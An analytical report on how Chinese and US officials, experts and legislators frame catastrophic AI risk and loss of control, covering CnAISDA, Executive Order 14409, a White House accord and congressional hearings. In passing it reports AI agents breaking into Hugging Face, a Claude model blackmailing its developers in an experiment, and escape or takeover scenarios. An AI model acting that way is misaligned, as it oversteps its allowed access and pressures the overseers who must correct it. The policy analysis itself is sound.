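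At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists said so publicly, replying to the US-based researcher Max Tegmark. The following month the party's Third Plenum called for AI safety oversight, and rival would-be institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a national institute. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had already announced a safety network. In September he showed a United Nations audience a slide with a name similar to the one the association eventually took.

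The result was CnAISDA, a network of existing bodies launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris. It gave nobody a clear victory, and its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, had done little work on AI policy abroad. Singer and colleagues suspect it may have been included to represent industry and balance the safety specialists. Tsinghua is the centre of the network and provides its address and telephone number. The best-known people associated with the network are Xue, Zeng, China's only Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, who is a computer scientist, and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs.

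Fu said the association had government support, but it is unclear which ministry gave it. When Singer and colleagues wrote, the association seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, while its British counterpart had about £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. It did not test models itself, although several of its members do. Its website was only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

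The founding statement is bolder than the organisation itself. The English version mentions AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and the Chinese version expresses the same idea. But the English version proposes setting "early warning thresholds" for such systems, while the Chinese version mentions only giving early warning. The Chinese wording is weaker because setting a threshold commits somebody to measuring what a model can do and acting on the result.

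Singer and colleagues believe that the people behind CnAISDA are sincerely worried and that the government backed them mainly to take part in international discussions. They also suggest that the group may have influenced Xi's speech to the Politburo in April 2025. That is possible, but the speech came only two months after CnAISDA's launch, and its safety passage mostly extended existing policy. CnAISDA may lose its diplomatic role, which Geopolitechs predicted in 2025 would pass to the new world AI organisation in Shanghai.

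### Experts who expect the worst

Yao gave perhaps the starkest public warning by any prominent Chinese scientist. In July 2024, at the World AI Conference, China's main AI event, he said people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Officials and companies were present. The warning did his career no visible harm, and a year later he was running Tsinghua's new College of AI.

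He had made the argument more carefully two months before in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Its co-authors included Yao, Xue and Zhang Yaqin, another Tsinghua professor, and Tsinghua's school of public policy published a full Chinese translation.

Zeng spoke of possible human extinction when he briefed the UN Security Council in 2023. In November 2025 he helped lead a report for the World Internet Conference, an event organised by the CAC, that described risks from frontier AI to "even human survival" and discussed loss of control as systems approach superintelligence. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* covers the report and a government white paper from the same period. Concordia AI believes the white paper was the first policy document issued directly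 by the central government to highlight the danger of combining AI with dual-use chemicals.

National security specialists have also taken up the theme. Lu Chuanying, a scholar of international relations at Tongji University in Shanghai, argued in February 2025 that existential risk belongs on the national security agenda, and he warned against using opaque AI systems in nuclear command. His essay appeared in *People's Tribune*, a journal run by the party's main newspaper. In a talk to Alibaba two months later, he ranked existential risk above military dangers, according to AI Safety in China. In March 2025, researchers at a think tank under the science ministry described how AI might help someone design a toxin or model a pathogen's spread. They proposed a register of institutions that work with dual-use technology.

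Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains officials, used the Chernobyl disaster as a metaphor for an AI accident and argued that designers should plan for the worst case, with safety thresholds and backup systems. A student's paper does not represent the school's position, but it suggests that a young scholar of national security can choose this subject without seeming odd.

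### Experts who see an American obsession

Other scholars think the whole discussion borrows too much from the United States. One is Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often meets officials from the planning and foreign ministries. His *China's AI Strategy*, which first appeared in a university journal in September 2025, compares the American approach with the Daoist pursuit of immortality. Americans, he writes, believe that a large general-purpose model will one day suddenly reach enlightenment and become godlike, and they fear that China might get there first. China takes what he considers the more practical path of building specialised systems that earn money. He expects the American investment boom to end like the dot-com bubble.

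Di worries that AI may divide society into those who control it and those it controls, turn employment into a privilege and intensify social conflict. He still advises China to move faster, and to offer cheap, open AI to developing countries, at a loss if necessary, before the Americans take those markets.

The dispute between Di and Yao depends on whether general-purpose models could become vastly more capable than people, perhaps quite suddenly. If they can't, preparing for a machine takeover wastes effort that China could put into jobs and inequality, but if they can, a policy of spreading open models around the world as quickly as possible looks reckless. Di presents the idea of a sudden breakthrough as something Americans take on faith. But in the month his essay came out, TC260 wrote in version 2.0 of its framework that such a leap "cannot be excluded". The idea now has an official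 Chinese source, so Di's description of a simple national difference no longer fits.

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University raise a narrower objection. They accept that AI poses risks to international security but reject the popular comparison with nuclear weapons. They argue that it exaggerates how alike the technologies are, both in themselves and in how they cause harm. They also argue that it casts China and the United States as the two superpowers of a new cold war and so leaves out every other country. Their objection concerns remedies, so someone who agrees with Yao about the danger could still accept it and look for a model of cooperation other than arms control.

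People who worry about extreme risks also disagree with one another, above all about open models. In the article announcing CnAISDA, Fu Ying disputed Yoshua Bengio's view that publishing powerful models openly could end in catastrophe. She conceded that open models are easier to misuse but argued that more people can find and fix their faults. Her position coincides with China's commercial interest, though many Western developers also hold it.

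### Obedient machines and human judgement

Part of the confusion comes from the word *shikong*, loss of control. In 2025 Tsinghua CISS, a centre that Fu leads, published a bilingual glossary, *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)*. The glossary states that Chinese writing had no established definition of *shikong* as applied to AI, and it distinguishes two dimensions of the term. In one, the machine stops working according to its rules or people's wishes. In the other, people lose the ability to direct and manage it.

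The *Qiushi* essay of 16 July 2026 on preserving human judgement is closer to the second. Its definition of human control is broad and, according to Arcesati's summary for DigiChina, also covers people's "subjectivity", roughly their capacity to act as independent agents.

On the broad definition, people can lose control of an AI system that never disobeys them. Doctors at a county hospital, for example, might approve whatever a diagnostic system recommends, even though any of them may overrule it. After ten years, few of them could make the diagnosis alone, and their right to overrule the system would be a formality. Testing whether models resist being shut down would not detect this problem.

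The essay's concern has roots in version 2.0 of the regulators' safety framework, which warns that reliance on AI could erode people's ability to learn and do research independently, and that users may become emotionally dependent on humanlike products. The concern also suits the party, which has its own reasons for wanting accountable officials to keep making decisions. The broad definition does not rule out the narrow one, but it may change how officials respond. For example, a ministry could meet the demand for human judgement by requiring a signature on every automated decision, without checking whether the model behind it deceives its testers.

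### The press and the public

The state press can discuss human extinction. In Jiang's China Daily article, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory claims that the safety framework protects "the long-term survival of humanity". China Daily is written in English for foreigners, so this proves little by itself, but the researcher had first published his commentary on the CAC's website. In a Chinese-language explainer, the law professor Hong Yanqing wrote that the framework had brought existential risks into policy, giving weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI behaviour as examples. After the Third Plenum in 2024, a provincial official called in the People's Daily for research on the controllability of large general-purpose models.

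Television gives the mass audience much less discussion of these risks. The day after Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026, the state broadcaster devoted an edition of *Topics in Focus* to it. The English text, CCTV's *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026), is mostly about growth, industry and help for poorer countries. Near the end the narrator repeats Xi's phrase about measures "to forestall loss of control", but none of the four Chinese experts interviewed explains it. One of them, Xue Lan, had co-written a warning of irreversible loss of control in 2024, but on the programme he talked about inclusive development and the languages and cultures neglected in AI. His interests may have broadened, or the editors may have cut his other remarks. He had not dropped the subject, since that same month he joined Bengio at a Shanghai forum on frontier AI safety that discussed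 AI systems able to improve themselves.

Events abroad have probably done more than speeches to make the danger concrete for Chinese officials and specialists. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, heightened Chinese concern that frontier AI had become a real cyber threat rather than an abstract risk, according to an Asia Society commentary that May. But because this is a fear of being attacked, most likely with an American tool, it can strengthen the case for racing to develop AI as easily as the case for restraint.

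Public opinion is harder to establish, because press coverage shows what editors are allowed to print, not how many readers are worried. Surveys are hard to interpret too, because Chinese specialists have not agreed on what it means for AI to "lose control". If a pollster asks whether that might happen, one respondent will think of a driverless car, another of fake videos and a third of machines that resist being switched off. A useful question would describe the event instead of using the phrase.

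Censorship affects some survey answers more than others. Xi himself has spoken of both the promise and the dangers of AI, so respondents can safely express either hope or fear. Answering whether the government is managing the technology well is riskier, since an honest answer may be critical. Censorship also influences opinion before a survey takes place. People who have heard of loss of control only as a phrase at the end of a television programme may report little concern because they have never heard the argument behind it, and a survey would not distinguish them from people who heard the argument and were not persuaded.

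### The limits of open argument

Chinese experts can evidently argue in public that AI may destroy humanity, and others can answer that superintelligence is an American fantasy. They can also disagree about whether open models are safe, and criticise Chinese products. For example, Beijing-based Concordia AI, which tests frontier models, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This freedom suggests that the leadership has not settled the question. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, from May 2026, likewise said that China's leaders had put AI safety on the agenda but had not made up their minds about it.

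Experts who are allowed to speak do not necessarily influence policy. Geopolitechs judged in 2025 that academics were debating AI governance intensely with little apparent effect on policy. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* includes a similar assessment from summer 2026: regulators remained focused on controlling content, and proposals about loss of control were unlikely to gain traction. The regulator's warnings that September count against this assessment, although issuing warnings takes less commitment than making rules.

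Politics limits whom Chinese writers can blame for catastrophic AI risk. In the Chinese texts on the subject, the danger comes from the technology itself, from terrorists and criminals, or from foreign governments, and the remedy is usually more state supervision. Western writers often also warn that a government could use AI to make its own power permanent. A Chinese author who applied this idea to the Communist Party would almost certainly face the ordinary censorship of political speech, however technical the argument. Sheehan and Singer remark that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the party's control, and official documents treat the two kinds of control as one.

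The same limit applies to the most ambitious proposals for reform. A group led by Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has been drafting a model AI law since 2023. The March 2025 version, which has no official standing, would require licenses for high-risk uses of AI and protect employees who report serious dangers or falsified safety tests. Under Article 70, central government departments would set up the channels for those reports, so an engineer who discovered that a laboratory had hidden a dangerous result would report it to the state.

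## How the White House has framed AI risk and the race with China

Joe Biden's administration wanted both to test AI for danger and to stay ahead of China in the field. In September 2022, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. A month later, the Commerce Department restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. In October 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. It required companies to tell the government if they were training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No publicly known model had then reached that scale. In a 2024 memorandum, Biden combined the two aims, directing the government to lead the development of safe AI and to use AI for national security, according to *National Security Memorandum on AI*,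 an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His administration has still warned of dangers related to AI, at different times citing Chinese dominance, excessive regulation, engineered viruses and hacking. It has said much less about loss of control, and in September 2026 Trump called the idea of AI taking over a hoax.

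### Vance in Paris and in Rome

Vice-President JD Vance gave the administration's first major speech on AI in Paris on 11 February 2025, at a summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park. He said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He added that safety concerns would not disappear, but he wanted governments to focus on opportunity.

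In Paris, Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a young industry and said authoritarian governments were using AI for surveillance, propaganda and military power. He cautioned other countries against buying cheap, subsidised technology from such governments, clearly referring to China. He also told his audience to be suspicious when a large company asks for safety rules, because the rules may protect it from competitors. He did not explain how an AI system itself might cause harm.

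Vance sounded more worried three months later, in a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times. Douthat asked about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race between the United States and China ends with AI systems escaping human control. Vance said he had read it, but much of his own concern was about how chatbots affect the way people relate to one another. Douthat then asked whether the government could call a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

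The speech and the interview differ partly because of their audiences. In Paris, Vance was trying to talk European governments out of regulating American companies, and admitting doubt would have weakened his case. In Rome, he did not rule out a pause, but he had no answer for what to do about China.

### Viruses and tests in the action plan

On 23 July 2025, the White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), whose main title is "Winning the Race", with three executive orders. In the plan's opening passage, Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged" global technological dominance a national security imperative. None of the orders dealt with catastrophic risk. According to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), one told agencies to buy only ideologically neutral language models, another sped up the construction of data centres,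 and the third promoted exports of American AI.

The administration's AI plan discusses catastrophic risks in sections that drew less attention than its title. One warns that the most powerful systems may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test frontier models for these abilities. The center is Biden's AI Safety Institute, which the administration had renamed the month before, dropping the word "safety". The plan therefore kept a central part of Biden's safety policy.

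The biosecurity section says AI could open new ways for malicious people to make dangerous pathogens, and proposes controls on synthetic DNA rather than on AI models. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to order synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen the sequences and verify their customers. Suppliers would share information so that a customer rejected by one could not simply go to another. These controls would help even after a model had leaked, because someone with perfect instructions for making a virus would still need the DNA. However, the purchasing requirement would not cover foreign laboratories or private ones that take no federal money.

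Another section says that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommends military-funded research on understanding and controlling AI systems, on the grounds that armed forces cannot rely on an unpredictable system where lives are at stake. The section does not discuss systems that deliberately evade their operators. The plan, like Xi, also encourages companies to release open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

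The plan blames foreign governments for a large share of security problems. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's guide for businesses, identifies vigilance against foreign adversaries as one of the plan's themes, with export controls and security screening among the tools. The plan's sections on weapons show that officials were concerned about more than China and also understood how an American model could contribute to a catastrophe.

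At the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, Trump called on every country to stop developing biological weapons and blamed reckless experiments abroad for the COVID-19 pandemic. He said his administration would help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust, but did not explain how AI would detect a hidden laboratory. The convention has banned such weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors, so a working system would fill a gap.

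In that speech, Trump attributed the danger to human scientists and presented AI mainly as part of the remedy. He added that AI "can be dangerous", an early case of his naming the risk before foreign leaders. He did not say how it could be dangerous, although his own action plan had described one way two months earlier.

### A safety review returns, without compulsion

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos gave the administration a more immediate concern than engineered viruses. The model was good at finding flaws in software, which made it useful to both attackers and defenders. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, such as large technology companies and banks, and by early June it was adding another 150 organisations, according to Fortune (2026).

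On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins by praising the removal of regulations and then acknowledges that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". It sets up a review in several steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.
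2. The director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model in development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
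5. The two sides choose partners for early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can repair weaknesses before attackers find them.

The developer can refuse to take part. The order also states that nothing in the review authorises compulsory licences or permits for new models.

An earlier draft of the AI executive order asked for 90 days of access. According to Craig McDonogh, a consultant cited by PPC Land (2026), Trump postponed signing it after objections from the industry and from the investor David Sacks, his former White House AI adviser. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the signed version as friendlier to business. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the final order as an important step.

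PPC Land points out that the reasoning resembles that of the Biden policy Trump had abolished 17 months earlier, since both presidents wanted the government to learn about powerful models before the public could use them. Biden required companies to report, while Trump invites them to. But Trump's officials can examine the model itself, and a National Security Agency test may find things that a company's own report omits. The new review is also narrower because it measures skill at cyberattacks, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help design a pathogen.

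### Is punishment a guardrail?

The administration had meanwhile acted harshly against one AI company, Anthropic. When contract negotiations broke down, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". According to The Ringer's *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology* (2026), this label is normally for Chinese companies suspected of spying. Dean Ball, a senior AI adviser in Trump's White House until summer 2025, described the decision as close to a tyrannical attack on private property.

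Trump later presented the ban as a safety measure. In a Fox News interview in September 2026, he said that the United States had guardrails and that Anthropic had done something "very bad", so "we shut them down fast". The ban is a weak example of a guardrail. It followed a contract dispute and stopped Anthropic from selling to the government, not from building models. A federal judge had also ruled it illegal before the interview, as Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist* reports.

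### The September accord

Pressure for stronger measures grew after July 2026, when autonomous agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Trump rejected the idea.

Vance's response combined his two positions from 2025. He said AI companies begging for regulation reminded him of a "Trojan Horse", much the same suspicion he had voiced in Paris. According to 凤凰网's *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026), which relays a CBS report, he also said that the risks did concern the government and that any rules had to be smart and careful. Later that week he compared the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to Victor Frankenstein. He said, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," and added that if it was too late to stop, they should build a defence against it.

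Salon's *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that Vance differed from Trump in tone but not in substance. That is fair on policy, because Vance did not propose that the government stop anyone. But he conceded more than Trump does, because telling a company to stop building a monster means accepting, at least for the sake of argument, that there could be one.

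On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the name for AI that Trump had lately adopted. (OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company.) The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the one-page text at length. Each company promises four layers of control:

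- monitoring of what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members who receive the reports and see that the company fixes problems.

The first promise covers cyber, biological and chemical threats. It also says models must not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This is the closest any of these documents comes to loss of control, since a model that breaks into a system without being told to is acting against its operators' intentions, as in an AI takeover but on a smaller scale. Trump put his name to the document after dismissing the fear of AI takeover as a hoax earlier the same month, in a call to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

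The accord is a weak safeguard. It contains no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standard they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company could hire a friendly evaluator, give it a narrow task and truthfully report that it had kept the promise. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the companies had agreed to grade "each other's homework", which he thought much better than each grading its own. Companies reviewing each other may have the expertise, but they would all lose money if a review led to strict rules for the whole industry.

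Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it made self-regulation Washington's official response to the summer's failures. However, the accord leaves room to turn its promises into laws or regulations later. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

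Five days later, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, during Trump's first term. The accord borrows outside auditors and independent board committees from securities regulation, but companies that mislead the commission can face fines and lawsuits. A president cannot create such powers by appointment, so Clayton would need a new law or the help of an agency that already has them to use them against an AI company.

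### "I don't mind guardrails"

On 6 November, three days after Republicans lost both houses of Congress, Trump gave an interview to Douthat, who had questioned Vance in Rome, on CBS's *60 Minutes*. Trump said he was generally willing to work with the Democrats, and when Douthat asked about AI safety in particular, he said he would "absolutely" work with them (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026).

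Trump said "I don't mind guardrails," but he did not want to put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) describes this as showing some openness to guardrails and reports that he left the extent of any safeguards unclear.

Douthat told Trump that heads of AI companies had spoken of a 10 percent chance of their technology destroying humanity. According to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, Trump replied that China would have the technology anyway, that the risk was less real than people said and that it could be managed. Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that racing China "makes it worth the risk". Other reports treat those words as part of a question from Douthat, which is more likely, because Douthat's next words were "Or you just think the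 risk is not real?" On that reading, Trump denied that the chance of extinction was anywhere near 10 percent, and did not claim that beating China would justify such a risk.

When Douthat asked who was managing the risk, Trump named the Justice Department. He said somebody had reported the head of one of the big AI companies for doing "something bad with AI", and that officials had told the man to get ready for jail and kiss his wife good night. Trump said the man then changed everything, but would not name him. SMARTmania's *„Dejte manželce pusu na dobrou noc* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the story and no legal proceedings have come to light. Even if the story is true, it describes one threat made after one report. Such a system depends on somebody knowing about the danger and telling the government.

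### Why a Chinese lead counts as the catastrophe

Nobody in the administration has set out its whole argument in one place, but it can be assembled from these statements:

1. Very capable AI will decide which country has economic and military superiority.
2. China will build it whatever the United States does. "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," Trump told CBS.
3. China would use its lead to dominate other countries, and would accept no limits on itself.
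4. American rules slow American companies and leave Chinese ones alone.

If all four are true, a safety regulation that slows American companies makes the worst outcome more likely. Vance described that outcome most vividly, as enslavement to Chinese AI. Trump described it more mildly on CBS as "an unbelievable disadvantage".

Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, criticizes this reasoning in his 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*. He argues that the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but that if nobody knows how to control the most capable AI systems, a race to build them is closer to a suicide race. Both sides would lose as soon as either finished, because an escaped system would harm Americans even if an American company had trained it.

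The two sides are weighing the risk of losing control of an AI system against the risk of a Chinese lead. To use invented numbers, suppose a testing rule lowers the chance that an American laboratory disastrously loses control of a system from 5 percent to 3 percent, but raises the chance of a Chinese lead from 20 percent to 25 percent. If a Chinese lead would be just as bad as the loss of control, the rule does more harm than good, because it adds five percentage points to one risk to remove two from the other. If a Chinese lead would be only a tenth as bad, those five points count as half a point and the rule is clearly worthwhile. Anyone who is certain about the rule must therefore have a view on both how likely an accident is and how bad Chinese dominance would be.

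Trump avoids the comparison by putting the risk that an American system escapes control close to zero. If that risk is zero, safety rules bring no benefit and even a small delay is unjustified. He has offered little evidence for his estimate of the risk. His own accord asks companies to prevent unintended hacking because their agents had already done it, although breaking into a website is much less serious than taking over the world.

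The administration has a better answer, which Vance came close to giving in Rome. If an uncontrolled system is dangerous whoever builds it, a Chinese one is too, and an American pause would not prevent it. American restraint might even make an accident more likely if Chinese laboratories were less careful. Tegmark's objection shows that winning the race would not be safe, but not that stopping alone would be safer, so it supports limits on both countries. Vance mocked that remedy in September as "a one world governance structure", though two governments could agree on limits without a world government.

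Trump also said on CBS that China was a year behind the United States, which weakens his case against delay. If he is right, a 30-day review would use up about a twelfth of that lead, and the 90-day review in the draft order would have used up a quarter. The delays would not add up from one model to the next, provided that companies kept working on the next model during each review. The government would get each model first, and the public would get it one review period later. A one-year lead is long enough to allow for that, but not for a moratorium of several years.

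He also said that China "has no guardrails". This is false as stated, because China has binding rules on generative AI, but a more careful claim would be defensible, since none of those rules requires a test for loss of control. When Douthat objected that a totalitarian state is a guardrail, Trump agreed that whatever Xi says goes. But if Xi can restrain Chinese companies at will, he might be able to keep a promise to do so, which makes an agreement easier to imagine.

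The chip trade is the hardest part of the policy to reconcile with the argument that a Chinese lead would be a catastrophe, because a government convinced of that should want to keep the best chips from Chinese laboratories. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. Supporters of such sales reply that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and deprive Chinese chipmakers of customers, but that reasoning suits a competition for market share much better than a contest for survival.

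### What the companies have to do

The table separates the administration's main measures by their legal force.

| Measure | Date | Whom it binds | What it requires of AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation of Biden's order | January 2025 | federal agencies | nothing; it ended the duty to report large models and test results |
| Action plan | July 2025 | nobody directly | nothing |
| Three orders issued with the plan | July 2025 | federal agencies | neutrality standards for language models sold to the government |
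| Order against state AI laws | December 2025 | federal agencies | nothing; it aims to remove duties imposed by states |
| Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | federal agencies | nothing; companies may volunteer models for review |
| White House accord | September 2026 | nobody legally | four layers of control, by promise |
| Super Intelligence Force | October 2026 | nobody, by the appointment alone | nothing |

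Executive Order 14409 gave agencies some useful duties. Officials had 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian networks and to form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs. These defences work against foreign hackers, criminals and runaway American AI agents, so officials can build them without agreeing on which danger is greatest.

The most specific binding rules for American developers come from the states, and the White House is trying to remove them. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked Sacks to help prepare a single federal law to replace them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the outcome depends on judges and Congress.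 Lautier comments that Trump opposes the guardrails that exist and accepts only those not yet written.

Trump replied after the September meeting that the country already had regulation "automatically" through the Justice Department and the FBI, according to Business Standard's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Executive Order 14409 likewise directs prosecutors to prioritize crimes committed with AI. The criminal laws involved are binding and suited to cases such as someone using a model to rob a bank.

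Criminal laws are poorly suited to loss of control over AI. The main federal law against hacking generally requires a person to have broken in knowingly or intentionally. If an AI agent enters another company's network without instructions, prosecutors may struggle to find anyone who intended it. They could look for recklessness in how the company tested the agent, but the administration has set no compulsory standard for such tests, so a court would have little to judge the company against. Prosecution also comes after the harm, too late to prevent the catastrophe Douthat was asking about.

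## AI risk in the US Congress and the 2026 elections

In 2023, members of Congress heard expert witnesses discuss catastrophic AI risk at length for the first time. By November 2026, many members were campaigning on AI, and two political networks funded largely by the industry had spent more than $100 million on their races. No federal law yet required developers to test frontier models for danger.

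### Two hearings in 2023

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led the Senate subcommittee that held the first hearings. *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of the 16 May 2023 hearing, shows how unfamiliar the idea of extinction was. Blumenthal read out a line by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested that Altman may have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. Altman replied about jobs, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry, had to point out that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told the senators what was.

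Altman asked for regulation that day, including licences and tests for models above a certain capability level. Senators from both parties, among them the Republican Lindsey Graham, supported a federal agency for AI, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Ten weeks later, Blumenthal talked quite differently. He said that what held people's attention was the image of a machine "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating", and he wanted an agency that would research countermeasures as well as write rules. The committee's record of the July hearing also contains three specific warnings:

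- Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI tools could already supply, unreliably, some of the expert knowledge needed to make a bioweapon, and might supply all of it in two or three years.
- Yoshua Bengio warned of losing control of superhuman systems and advised governments to stop companies from publishing more large models.
- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked for a compulsory kill switch for any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself.

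Amodei also connected safety with rivalry, arguing that if the United States secured its supply of chips, it would have enough "breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies without giving up its lead. The Trump administration later treated caution as a threat to the lead rather than something the lead made possible.

The senators soon returned to familiar topics. Blumenthal first asked about false information in the 2024 election, and Hawley first asked about Google's stake in Anthropic. The two had already introduced a bill to deny AI companies the legal shield that protects social media companies, so that people could sue them. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, warned that unless Congress acted soon it could "decay into not just partisanship but inaction".

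Interest in frontier models had weakened by the spring of 2024. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes months of lobbying by IBM and its allies, after which Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair of the House AI task force, called licences for frontier models "the wrong path". His Democratic co-chair, Ted Lieu, said that being scared wasn't enough and he needed to know which harm a law was meant to prevent. His request was reasonable, but Amodei and Russell had each answered it in sworn testimony the year before.

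### Loss of control at a hearing about China

On 25 June 2025, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI "must lead". The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, opened with a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thought it was the most serious discussion Congress had yet held of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match people at most mental tasks.

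Members linked the danger to China in different ways. Krishnamoorthi said neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until "we know it's safe", and promised an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and obey the laws that apply to people. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and then whether any country might, "including our own". Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed an agreement like the Geneva Conventions but described it as a way to limit what adversaries might do.

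Republicans also raised the subject. Neal Dunn of Florida brought up an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude blackmailed its developers, and Nathaniel Moran of Texas asked about AI systems that automate AI research. Dusty Johnson of South Dakota said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, which quotes these exchanges, argues that such awareness would have been unthinkable a few months earlier.

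The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was less impressed, writing in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that most of the talk assumed winning was what mattered, often without explaining what winning meant beyond market share. The committee's remit probably explains some of this, since members worried about loss of control can raise it there as something that might happen in Beijing, without criticising an American company. But Tokuda's question comes close to Max Tegmark's objection to the race, that an escaped system would harm both countries no matter who built it.

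### Overriding the states

In the same week, Republicans were fighting one another over whether states could regulate AI. The House had passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have blocked most state and local AI rules for ten years. The Senate's budget procedure allows only provisions about federal money, so the bill's drafters tied the ban to broadband grants, and a state that enforced its own AI rules would lose funding. The parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its procedure, wanted the text to make clear that states risked losing money only from a new $500 million fund, not from the whole $42.5 billion programme. Transformer pointed out that California and New York might decide to regulate anyway if only the smaller fund was at stake.

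Republican senators Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Rand Paul reportedly asked their leader to drop the ban. Republican representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she would not vote for "the development of skynet and the rise of the machines", referring to the computer network that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. If Anyone Builds It quotes her remark in *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* Greene also objected on states' rights grounds, and many other opponents of the ban had no view on whether machines might turn against people. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

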